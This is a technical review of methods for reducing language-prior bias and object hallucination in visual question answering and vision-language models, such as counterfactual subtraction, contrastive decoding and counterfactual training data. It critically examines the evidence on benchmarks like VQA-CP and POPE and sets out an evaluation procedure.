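| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | VQA-CE easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.49 | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | +12.31 | +0.35 | −3.57 |
| Random-image regularizer | +15.63 | +0.50 | −0.48 |
| Learned-Mixin +H with synthetic examples | +19.21 | +0.45 | −14.61 |

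The largest improvement on the counterexamples was half a point, which could be chance variation between training runs. The method with the largest gain on VQA-CP lost almost 15 points on the easy set. Dancette and colleagues conclude that these methods may exploit the shift between VQA-CP's training and test answers.

VQA-CE is a hard test for methods that target only the question, because most of its shortcuts also involve objects in the image. VQA v2's balanced pairs also leave less language prior to remove. A method could therefore reduce the prior in data where it is strong and still show no gain on VQA-CE. But its users would need to know that their own data have such a prior and that the usual answers will change.

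### Keeping accuracy on both kinds of test

Niu, who was also the lead author of the CF-VQA paper, and Zhang largely accept this criticism. They write that many debiasing methods assume that the distribution of answers in the test set is very different from that in the training set, or even reversed, and are useful only when the test distribution is known in advance. Their Introspective Distillation trains a new, ordinary classifier, the student, to do well whether or not the test distribution matches the training distribution.

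The student learns from a trained debiasing model such as CF-VQA, which supplies two predictions for every training example. One uses the ordinary fused scores, including the prior, and the other uses the scores after subtraction. Niu and Zhang calculate the cross-entropy loss of each and set

w = L_ordinary / (L_ordinary + L_debiased)

target = w × correct answer + (1 − w) × debiased prediction

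The student learns mostly from the debiased prediction when the prior makes an example easy (L_ordinary is small), and mostly from the correct answer when the prior is misleading.

Suppose the ordinary prediction gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1 whatever color the bananas are, while the debiased prediction gives the correct color 0.5. For yellow bananas, the ordinary loss is 0.105 and the debiased loss is 0.693, so w is 0.13 and the target for "yellow" is 0.57. For green bananas, the ordinary loss is 2.303 and the debiased loss is still 0.693, so w is 0.77 and the target for "green" is 0.88. The student is therefore trained to give the correct color a higher probability when the bananas are green than when they are yellow.

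With CF-VQA as the teacher, on S-MRL with SUM, the results were as follows:

| Test | CF-VQA | Student |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 test, all | 55.05 | 55.17 |
| VQA-CP v2 test, other | 45.61 | 46.73 |
| Held-out in-domain, all | 57.86 | 59.96 |
| Held-out in-domain, yes/no | 66.24 | 66.81 |
| Held-out in-domain, other | 53.38 | 56.75 |
| VQA v2 after retraining, all | 60.94 | 63.40 |

Niu and Zhang call this the best of both worlds because the student's 63.40% on VQA v2 is slightly higher than ordinary S-MRL's 63.12%. But that score again comes from a copy retrained on VQA v2. The student trained on VQA-CP scored 90.79% on yes/no questions in the test but 66.81% on in-domain ones, where it gained only 0.6 points. It evidently inherited most of its teacher's tendency to reverse the usual answer. The gains on "other" questions are more convincing because they appear on the test and in-domain.

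The method did more for Learned-Mixin +H. In-domain accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 67.17% to 77.33%, while overall test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Part of the benefit comes from training a student. When Niu and Zhang used CF-VQA's debiased predictions as the only target, accuracy on VQA v2 rose to 62.62%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the full method's.

### A procedure for checking a debiased model

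The following steps combine the recommendations of Teney and colleagues with the controls above. They apply to a classifier trained on VQA-CP, and most also apply to models that generate text.

1. Before training, set aside 8,000 random training questions for measuring in-domain accuracy, and a separate sample for choosing settings. Do not use the test set for either purpose. With 8,000 questions, the sampling error on an accuracy near 65% is about one point in either direction.

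2. Train the model once and test the same weights on the in-domain questions and the test set. For a method like CF-VQA, record the answers from the fused scores, from the main model alone, and after subtraction. Comparing them separates the effect of training from that of subtraction. An ordinary classifier, tuned with equal care, serves as the baseline.

3. Report yes/no, number and "other" questions separately on both sets. If yes/no accuracy rises on the test and falls by a similar amount in-domain, the model has probably replaced one default answer with another. A gain on "other" questions with no in-domain loss is much better evidence of improved use of the image.

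4. Run controls that cannot see the image: random answers from the inverted training frequencies, and the rarer training answer every time. If the debiased model does not clearly beat both on yes/no and number questions, its accuracy there is weak evidence of better vision. Also replace the component that supposedly explains the gain with an uninformative one, as Shrestha and colleagues did with random regions.

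5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the average and the spread. On GQA-OOD, RUBi's tail accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a single run could easily give a misleading ranking.

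## Subtraction in models that generate text

CF-VQA can subtract the question's contribution because it has a separate branch for the question. A vision-language model has no such branch, but anyone with access to its logits can run it on both the real image and a degraded copy and compare the results. *Contrastive decoding* chooses each generated token after subtracting the logits of the degraded run from those of the real one.

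### Two runs for every token

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known version, VCD. Its purpose is to reduce object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that are not in the picture. They add random noise to the image in several hundred small steps, until little of it is recognizable, and give each candidate token the score

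combined logit = (1 + a) Z(q, v) − a Z(q, v*)

where Z(q, v) is the token's logit with the real image v, Z(q, v*) is its logit with the noised image v*, and a sets the strength of the contrast. The default is a = 1. The method needs no training, but the model has to process everything twice.

The method assumes that adding noise to the image makes the model rely more on its prior. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, the probability of "black" fell, and "yellow" and "green" became the more likely answers.

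Suppose that a model sees the photograph of green bananas and must choose the next word after "The bananas are":

| Quantity | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the image | 3 | 2.5 |
| Logit with the noised image | 3 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 |
| Combined logit, a = 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Probability before | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability after | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The real image does not change the logit for "yellow", which the model already scores highly without it, but raises the logit for "green" by two. The contrast adds this difference a second time, which puts "green" ahead of "yellow". Any value of a above 0.25 would be enough.

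### The plausibility cutoff

A word's logit can differ greatly between the two runs even if the word isn't a sensible answer. Suppose "purple" has a logit of −1 with the real image and −7 with the noised one. Its combined logit is 5, so it would score higher than "green", although the model gave it a very low probability with the real image. The same weakness let "banana" score highest under CF-VQA's SUM function.

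VCD therefore discards unlikely tokens before choosing. It keeps a token only if its probability with the real image is at least β times that of the most likely token. With the default β of 0.1, the token's logit must be within 2.3 of the highest, so VCD keeps "green" and discards "purple". A high β can also remove the right answer. "Green" is 0.61 times as likely as "yellow" here, so with β at 0.7 the model could only answer "yellow", however large a is.

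When Leng and colleagues varied VCD's two settings, the cutoff mattered more than the contrast. On the part of the MME benchmark that tests for hallucination, LLaVA-1.5 scored 565 with ordinary sampling. With VCD, its score stayed between 578 and 592 as the contrast strength, α, varied from 0.25 to 1. Raising the cutoff, β, from 0 to 0.5 with α at 1 increased the score from 577 to 635.

### The link to the total indirect effect

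Tang and colleagues connect VCD to CF-VQA by rearranging its formula. The combined logit equals Z(q, v) + a[Z(q, v) − Z(q, v*)], and they identify the bracket with the TIE. Because the softmax raises e to the power of each logit, the sum becomes a product:

p_VCD(y) ∝ exp[Z(q, v)] × exp(a × TIE) ∝ p(y) × exp(a × TIE)

where p(y) is the token's original probability. For the green bananas, "yellow" keeps its 0.62, while "green" goes from 0.38 to 0.38 × e², or 2.79. Rescaling so that they add up to one gives 0.18 and 0.82, as in the table.

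Strictly, the bracketed term is the image's total effect for a given question, not the TIE, because the noised run does not hold any mediator at its no-treatment value. No part of the network was trained specifically to capture the language prior, so the method relies on the noised run to reproduce it.

VCD also keeps the original score, which CF-VQA drops when it ranks the answers. Another way to write the combined logit is

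Z(q, v*) + (1 + a)[Z(q, v) − Z(q, v*)]

For "green" this is 0.5 + 2 × 2, or 4.5. The sum includes the full score from the noised run, and the image's effect is multiplied by 1 + a. VCD therefore keeps the prior and amplifies whatever the image adds. Keeping the prior may be an advantage when it contains useful context, such as the fact that the next word should be a color. The ranking approaches that of the difference alone only when a is very large.

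CF-VQA replaces the missing image with a constant that favors no answer, whereas VCD uses an actual image of noise, which can itself affect the model's answer. If the noise stops the model from recognizing bananas, the logit of "yellow" could fall from 3 to 1 in the noised run. That drop of 2 would equal the drop for "green", so the contrast would leave "yellow" ahead by half a logit. A larger drop for "yellow" would increase its lead.

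A model that generates text selects each token separately, and the words it has already written become part of the input to both the original run and the degraded run. Once the model has written "yellow", both runs continue from that word, and subtracting one run's scores from the other's can no longer remove it.

### More runs, and a benchmark made from a model's own errors

A single noised image gives a rough estimate of the prior, so Tang and colleagues use several degraded images. Their method, Self-Critical Inference (SCI), also rewords the instructions, because vision-language models sometimes change their answers when only the prompt changes. It adds two terms:

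score = TC / τ₁ + VC / τ₂

The textual term, TC, is the highest logit a token receives under any of the prompts. The visual term, VC, is the token's logit with the real image minus its average logit over the degraded images. The subscript in SCI₃, SCI₅ and SCI₇ is the number of runs. SCI₇ uses the original input, three reworded prompts and three degraded images, one black and two noised. Running the inputs together as a batch takes 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as one ordinary run.

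The settings give the subtraction much more weight than VCD's default does. SCI₃ divides TC by 1.5 and VC by 0.2, so each logit of difference between the real and degraded images counts 7.5 times as much as a logit of ordinary score. Suppose that for the green bananas a reworded prompt gives "yellow" 2.8 and "green" 2.7. The higher value for each word across the original and reworded prompts is then 3 for "yellow" and 2.7 for "green", which become 2.0 and 1.8 after division. The differences between the real and degraded images, 0 and 2, become 0 and 10. "Green" therefore scores 9.8 higher than "yellow", compared with 1.5 higher under VCD.

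To test the method, Tang and colleagues built DRBench, which selects different questions for each model. They start with 13,251 questions from six existing benchmarks. A question enters the bias subset if the model gives the same wrong answer with the real image and with two degraded ones. It enters the sensitivity subset if two reworded prompts both change the model's answer. The two subsets together contain 3,270 questions for LLaVA-NeXT (8 billion parameters) and 1,756 for Qwen2-VL (7 billion).

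| Model and method | Bias subset | Both subsets combined | All 13,251 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.0 | 18.75 | 70.46 |
| with VCD | 14.71 | 27.89 | 70.66 |
| with SCI₅ | 26.08 | 34.19 | 70.79 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.11 | 14.52 | 80.58 |
| with VCD | 17.13 | 23.12 | 80.86 |
| with SCI₅ | 25.09 | 29.50 | 80.98 |

SCI₇ raises the bias-subset scores further, to 27.01% and 27.65%. Most of SCI's improvement comes from the degraded images. Qwen2-VL scores 28.46% on the combined subsets with two degraded images and no reworded prompts, but only 14.98% with two reworded prompts and no degraded images.

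But the bias subset contains only questions that the model got wrong, so changing its answers can raise the score but not lower it. LLaVA-NeXT scores zero because it always picks the most likely token and so repeats its wrong answers. Qwen2-VL scores slightly more because it samples, which sometimes produces a different answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, choosing at random among the three that the model did not pick would be right a third of the time. SCI₇ gets 24.86% of LLaVA-NeXT's multiple-choice questions right, but that figure includes questions on which it kept the wrong answer. The changed answers may therefore still be better than random, but the rise from zero is weak evidence that they are.

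The last column is more informative. SCI₅ adds about 505 correct answers on LLaVA-NeXT's combined subsets but about 44 over all 13,251 questions, so it must have lost around 460 on the questions outside the subsets. VCD similarly gains about 300 inside the subsets and loses about 270 outside them.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SCI might be tailored to a benchmark built with the same kinds of altered input, but they reply that it also helps each model on questions selected for the other. On those questions, SCI₅ raises Qwen2-VL from 60.31% to 62.78% and LLaVA-NeXT from 32.86% to 36.56%. These gains are more convincing, but about 7.3% of all the questions are in both selections. That is more than half of Qwen2-VL's selection, so LLaVA-NeXT was still tested largely on its own errors.

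### Other methods based on causal effects

*Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same causal graph as Niu and colleagues, with direct paths from text and image and a mediator that combines them. Li, Qu and colleagues aim to remove the direct effects by changing the network's internal activity instead of its logits. They use 50 sample images and captions to calculate how the activity changes when they mask parts of the images, replace true captions with false ones, or supply a black picture instead of no picture. They reduce each set of changes to its main direction and add these directions to the activity at every layer.

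What they call a natural direct effect is a total effect, like VCD's difference. Their formula for the image's effect is Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v*, F(t, v*)), where t is the text and F the mediator. The mediator changes along with the image, whereas a natural direct effect holds it fixed. The formulas also add a direction that runs from true captions to false ones, which seems backwards, though the sign of a direction calculated in this way is arbitrary.

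On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in the picture, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.49% to 89.10% when the absent objects were chosen at random. The lower figure is Leng and colleagues' average over three sets of images. They generated answers by sampling tokens, so the comparison leaves out the easiest alternative, always picking the most likely token. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 65% to 46%, or from 62 to 44 of 96 questions. That result used 50 samples, the best of four sizes tried on the same questions.

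The expert-routing method of *Beyond Spurious Signals* makes part of the correction during training. It fine-tunes three copies of a model. One learns the task normally. The other two are also trained on inputs that contain only misleading context, one from the image and the other from the text. They learn to give the wrong label for these inputs, so that the context stops predicting the right label. For each example, a router selects which copies to use and adds their outputs.

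The paper tests the method on sarcasm and sentiment, not on visual question answering. Qwen2-VL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 85.54 to 87.20 on sarcasm. The router is the weak point, sending 499 of the 569 examples that needed one of the special copies to the ordinary copy alone. A perfect router would raise the score to 91.59, but the labels that define perfect routing depend on the correct answers, so a real router can't be expected to reach that score.

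### A shift towards "yes"

Most of the evidence for VCD comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The object is present in half of the cases. In the other half, it is chosen at random (the random set), from the most common objects (the popular set), or from objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture (the adversarial set).

Leng and colleagues report that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random set, with COCO photographs, from 83.29% to 87.73%. They generated both sets of answers by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Their supplement reports a much smaller gain, from 87.10% to 88.49%, with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Recall (the share of present objects that the model confirmed) rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, while precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right)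 fell from 97.3% to 91.8%.

By those figures, the model's rate of answering "yes" for absent objects rose from 2.1% to 7.6%. The method was meant to prevent this error but made it more than three times as common. Overall accuracy rose only because the model had been missing nearly a quarter of the objects that were there.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, show that this shift can help or hurt, depending on the questions. They used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and greedy decoding:

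| Method | Accuracy: COCO random | Accuracy: GQA adversarial | "Yes" answers: COCO random | "Yes" answers: GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 80.9 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 78.0 | 46.4 | 63.3 |
| Noised image only | 76.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 41.3 |

The correct share of "yes" answers is 50%. VCD raised the model's share, which improved the balance on the COCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, but worsened it on the GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" too often.

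The last row explains the direction of the shift. A model that can make out nothing in a picture tends to answer "no", so subtracting the noised run favors "yes". Leng and colleagues had expected that run to be full of hallucinated objects. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" with the real image, and d* the same difference with the noised one. With a = 1, the new difference is 2d − d*, so the model answers "yes" whenever d is above d*/2. If d* is −2, the threshold moves from 0 to −1. Suppose the question is whether there is a dog in a picture that has none, and d is −0.6. The ordinary model would correctly answer "no", but with VCD it would answer "yes".

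To check whether a mere preference for "yes" could produce the gains, Yin and colleagues tried two methods that make no use of a degraded image. One adds the words "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On COCO photographs, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | Qwen-VL, random | LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial |
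|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 81.9 |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6 | 90.2 | 87.3 | 83.7 |
| "Yes" when the answers are close | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 83.6 |

The prompt does about as well as VCD. On the random set, it does slightly better on one model and slightly worse on two others. Choosing "yes" in close cases beats VCD in all nine combinations of model and question set. As with the inverted answers on VQA-CP, a rule that contains no visual information can match the method, so the benchmark score can't show that the method improves the use of the image.

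The gains disappeared on tests where "yes" has no such advantage. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the perception part of MME from 1,475 to 1,390.

### What greedy decoding explains

Sampling is a poor way to answer yes/no questions. If a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, as in one of Yin and colleagues' examples, sampling produces the less likely answer about one time in eleven. The plausibility cutoff prevents this by removing "yes", which is less than a tenth as likely as "no", so the model always answers "no". For confident answers, sampling with the cutoff is the same as greedy decoding.

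Much of the gain over sampling therefore does not come from the contrast. In Leng and colleagues' results, switching from sampling to greedy decoding without VCD raises accuracy from 83.29% to 87.10%, 86% of the improvement they report for VCD. Yin and colleagues applied the cutoff alone to sampling on GQA photographs, with three models and three question sets. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.0 for full VCD. The cutoff accounts for about 70% of the gain on these figures, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of it. The shift towards "yes" may explain some of the rest.

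Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the comparison to free-form captions, where a preference for "yes" cannot help. They had three models describe 500 COCO photographs and counted the captions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture. Lower percentages are better:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
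|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD includes the same cutoff as the third row, so the difference between the second and third rows is the effect of adding the contrast. The contrast made captions 4 to 5 points worse for all three models. Greedy decoding was best for every model. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), which keeps only the least useful image tokens for its second run, did better than VCD on LLaVA-1.5, at 51.8%, but no better than greedy decoding.

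A caption's score reflects both the contrast's direct effect on the choice of an object's name and its effect on the text before that name. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five contrastive methods all made captions more descriptive, with more adjectives, numbers and spatial terms. They then had a model continue either a plain opening or one with extra description but no extra objects. Hallucinated objects appeared in 20.0% of continuations after the plain opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one, though the continuations were equally long. The more descriptive style that VCD encourages may therefore explain some of its poor results on captions.

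### Does the correction separate true from false?

To suppress hallucinations, a correction has to treat wrong "yes" answers differently from right ones. Bendre and colleagues tested whether methods do this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each question the model had answered "yes", they calculated how far each method pushed the answer towards "no". They then measured how well this push distinguished the 257 hallucinations from the 3,453 correct answers.

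Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. VCD scored 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes", by 3.3 logits on average, and the correct answers by 3.6. Increasing *a* would push those hallucinations further in the wrong direction.

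A test too crude to detect anything could produce a null result like this, so the researchers added an artificial correction that did separate the two groups. The test detected this correction even when it was 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' own shifts. The information was also available to the model, since from the eighth layer on a simple classifier could tell from the network's internal activity whether the object was in the picture. The contrast did not pick this up.

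Part of the reason may be that the noised run still carries information about which objects are present, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share. In the noised run, the same kind of classifier separated present from absent objects with an AUC of 0.777. Either some of the picture survived the noise, or the object's name was itself a clue, since common objects are more likely to be present.

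Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with adjustments that carry no information about the image. Adding one constant to the "yes" score of every question raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the best constant using the same questions, but this probably inflated the result only slightly, since they fitted a single number to 9,000 questions.

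For captions, they replaced the difference between the two runs with random Gaussian noise of a similar size and kept the cutoff. With this substitute, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% for VCD. The noise itself probably didn't help, since the cutoff alone gave 53.4%, and a gap of two points could easily be chance with 500 images. But if the contrast were helping, removing it should have made the captions worse.

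### Other choices of degraded input

These tests are strong evidence against VCD as Leng and colleagues proposed it. They are less conclusive about subtraction in general, because the result depends on the input to the second run. Bendre and colleagues obtained AUCs clearly above chance for Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), which keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt (0.639), and for SID (0.691). They dismiss these results because the ICD shifts are too small to change many answers, while SID pushes both groups towards "yes", though it pushes the hallucinations less.

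A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a contrast helps if it raises the right word's logit more than those of its competitors, even when it raises them all. Bendre and colleagues counted how often a method amplifies hallucinated words, which does not measure this difference. In their figures, SID raised the logits for the names of real objects more than those for hallucinated ones in all three models. For LLaVA-1.5, the average increase was 0.85 logits for real objects and 0.27 for hallucinated ones.

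Chen and colleagues measure this relative change directly. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs, most simply with one object that is in the picture and four that are not. This format removes the preference for "yes", and they compare the logits before any cutoff. For each question, they check whether the contrast raises the true object by more than it raises the false ones on average. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

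| Method | What it alters in the second run | Questions where the contrast favors the true object | Accuracy, a = 1 | Accuracy, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | Adds noise to the image | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | Adds a misleading instruction | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | Keeps the least useful image tokens | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | Alters the image's internal representation | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

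VCD shifted the model away from the correct answer on most questions, and a stronger contrast made the results worse. ICD and AvisC nearly always shifted it toward the correct answer, and their results improved further with a stronger contrast. SID corrected the most errors, 288, but also made 81 correct answers wrong, and it made more of them wrong as a increased.

AvisC raised accuracy in all eight combinations of four models and two question formats. On yes/no questions, it increased correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% of the present objects and reduced false ones from 8.1% to 7.0% of the absent objects, which a general shift towards "yes" could not do. The other methods are less reliable. With the larger InstructBLIP model, ICD favored the true object on only 5.6% of the single-answer questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

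The accuracy figures share a weakness with the original VCD results, because Chen and colleagues also generated the answers by sampling. A contrast that merely widened the existing gaps between the options would make the model choose its top-ranked option more often, and greedy decoding would do the same without a second run. The true object is also compared with an average that is easy to beat, because it includes three or more weak alternatives as well as the strongest one. AvisC may still bring out evidence that the model would otherwise underuse, but establishing this would require a comparison with greedy decoding.

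Another option is to degrade only part of the image. Leng and colleagues suggested blurring individual objects, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) proposes an object-aligned version of VCD.

The range of models and questions is narrow too. The method needs the logits of every candidate token, so researchers test it on open models, nearly all with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Several of these models date from 2023. Most of the questions ask whether an object is present, and for these the noised image fails because a picture of nothing suggests the answer "no". A noised image doesn't suggest an answer to a question about the color of bananas, so the model may fall back on "yellow", as the method requires.

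The closest test of that case is Tang and colleagues' evaluation on ViLP, the benchmark in which two of every three pictures contradict the expected answer. VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy there from 51.53% to 54.31% and Qwen2-VL's from 56.53% to 57.92%. It lowered both models' accuracy by about 1.5 points on the yes/no questions of MME. We would expect this pattern if subtraction works better against a real language prior than against object hallucination. But the ViLP gains are 20 and 10 questions out of 720, and the results do not separate the pictures that contradict the prior from those that agree with it.

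## Changing the data, the training or the prompt instead

Subtraction leaves the prior in the model and corrects for it when the model answers. The alternatives try to make the model rely less on the prior by adding training examples in which the usual answer is wrong, retraining the language model on text, or putting examples in the prompt.

### Masking what the answer depends on

CSS, the method from *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, copies training examples and removes something essential from each copy. In the green bananas example, it selects the detected objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer. It then estimates each object's contribution to the correct answer from the gradient of that answer's probability. It removes the strongest contributors until they account for more than 65% of the total on an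 exponential scale. Alternatively, it keeps the picture and blanks out the most influential word after the question's opening, probably "bananas" here.

CSS labels the copies automatically. It gives the model the question with only the removed objects. If the model answers "green" from the bananas alone, CSS sets the target for "green" to zero in the copy, on the assumption that the rest of the picture no longer supports that answer. The model learns from the copy only that the answer is not "green".

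Adding CSS to Learned-Mixin +H raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.45% to 58.95%, a record at the time. About two-thirds of the gain came from yes/no questions. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 61.64% to 59.91%. Adding CSS to plain UpDn raised VQA-CP v2 accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the masked copies do little without a question-only branch. CSS with Learned-Mixin +H also lost almost 15 points on the easy set in the tests by Dancette and colleagues.

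The paper reports that after training with CSS, the most influential objects were more relevant to the question. But it measured relevance with the same word similarity that CSS uses to choose which objects to remove, so the measure favors CSS. A later version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), also trains the model to distinguish examples that share a question type and answer from their masked copies.

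### Editing pictures and questions

*MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) gives most of its altered examples definite new answers. It deletes some or all instances of an object that the question mentions and fills the gap with a generative network. Deleting one of three dogs changes the answer to "How many dogs are there?" from "three" to "two". For color questions, it inverts the object's pixel colors, so yellow bananas become blue and the correct answer becomes "blue". It also edits questions by adding "not", substituting a misleading word, or masking a word. If the masked question has no definite answer, the target is a category such as "color".

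The 679,000 new examples outnumber the originals by about three to two. About 72% of them alter the question, and under 5% change a color. Mutant also adds a loss that compares each original with its altered copy, so that the model's two answers differ about as much as the two correct ones. Another component identifies the question's type and the answers that suit it.

On UpDn, the full method raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.74% to 61.72%. The new examples alone raised it to 50.16%, a little under half of the gain. They produced most of the improvement on "other" questions, raising accuracy from 46.05% to 50.14%, and the additions to the training brought it to 50.78%.

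Altering the questions alone gives much of the benefit. With LXMERT, a pretrained model, the full method scored 67.92% with only questions altered, 64.85% with only pictures altered, and 69.52% with both. The LXMERT version trained on VQA-CP also scored 88.56% on yes/no questions in the ordinary VQA test without retraining, which it could not have done by reversing the usual answers.

Mutant and CSS differ in how they combine with a question-only branch. Adding Learned-Mixin +H to Mutant lowered UpDn's overall accuracy to 55.38% and its accuracy on "other" questions by almost ten points. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that the penalty also removes useful associations, such as the one between "What sport" and the names of sports.

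Mutant needs object outlines, which people had drawn for the COCO photographs. *Overcoming Language Priors with Counterfactual Inference for Visual Question Answering* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for outlines by pairing questions with pictures from other examples and training the model to give the original answer a low probability, much as the random-image regularizer does. This raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 41.52% to 57.59%. Swapping questions and withholding one of the inputs brought it to 60.95%.

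The result depends heavily on when ordinary training switches to the mismatched examples. Switching at the 12th epoch (pass through the data) worked best. When Ren and colleagues switched at the 10th, accuracy peaked at 57.74% and fell to 32.49% four epochs later. They compared the switching points on the test set, whose answers a real user would not have.

### Whether added data defeats the test

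Niu and colleagues' objection that added examples change the training prior applies to all these methods. Suppose that 80 of 100 training photographs show yellow bananas and 20 show green ones. If CSS adds a copy of each photograph without the bananas, "yellow" is correct for 80 of the 200 examples. Mutant's color inversion would have the same effect, because it would add 80 photographs of blue bananas and 20 of pink ones. A classifier that ignored the pictures would then learn to give "yellow" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

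The objection is valid for the benchmark, because a weaker prior makes the task easier. But someone building a VQA system has no reason to keep the data biased. They should care more about whether the new answers are correct and whether the system stays accurate on ordinary questions.

Niu and colleagues describe CF-VQA and the generation of training examples as orthogonal, so a developer could add examples and then subtract any language prior that remains. Such combinations need testing, though, because Mutant did worse when combined with Learned-Mixin +H.

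### Counterfactual pairs for current models

Editing pictures has become cheap. For *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), a model picked a wrong answer option that one small edit to the picture could make true, and the image editor Qwen-Image-3.0 tried to make that edit, succeeding in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts. The editing took about 17 hours and cost roughly 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per successful edit.

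Checking the pictures takes more work. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two people inspect 936 pictures edited with Google's Gemini, and only 54.5% passed. About 90% of the edits to colors and sign shapes were usable, but only 36.4% of the edits to the number of an animal's legs were. Image generators may have the same priors that the pictures are meant to contradict.

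Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). It raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference:

loss = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p₀ the frozen copy's probability, and β a scaling factor. *Learning More from Less* (2026), a study of chart questions, uses each pair of pictures in two ways. In the banana example, the model should prefer "green" to "yellow" when the photograph shows green bananas. It should also give "green" a higher probability with that photograph than with a copy edited to show yellow bananas. A model that ignores the picture cannot meet the second requirement, because it gives "green" the same probability with either picture.

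*HII-DPO* (2026) creates rejected pictures by removing prominent objects but keeping the scene that leads a model to predict them. Random crops and similar photographs retrieved from a collection often lose that context, so they train the model less directly against the prior.

### Training against the prior in text

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Text-Anchored Cross-modal Transfer (TACT), a method that uses no pictures. It is based on the view that models already detect the unusual detail in an image, but the language model then overrides it.

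Their evidence for this view is suggestive. Qwen3-VL-8B missed 132 of 285 multiple-choice questions about pictures that defy common sense, and 109 of its wrong answers were the common-sense option. Asking it to describe the relevant detail before answering corrected 35 of the errors, but almost three-quarters remained, and some of those may be failures of vision. The right answer also appeared more often when the researchers sampled eight responses instead of one, but eight random guesses among four options would include the right answer 90% of the time.

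To build the training data, Ling and colleagues start from common facts, such as that strawberries are red. They ask the model about each fact in three wordings, ten times each, without a picture. If at least 24 of the 30 answers give the usual value, a second language model proposes alternatives. "Blue" passes the checks, but "white" is rejected because white strawberries exist. The second model then writes a scene of 60 to 100 words that presents the blue strawberry as ordinary. This text replaces the image and is followed by a question about it.

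They keep only the questions that the model answers with the usual value or otherwise gets wrong. If the model reasons correctly on a further attempt, that reasoning becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair, and reasoning that follows the prior becomes the rejected one. If no attempt succeeds, a larger model supplies the reasoning. They train on 4,864 ordinary fine-tuning examples and 2,966 preference pairs. Training updates only small matrices added to the language model, and the vision encoder stays unchanged.

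| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before | After TACT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of three counter-commonsense benchmarks | 66.8 | 80.4 |
| Answers that followed the prior | 31.5 | 18.2 |
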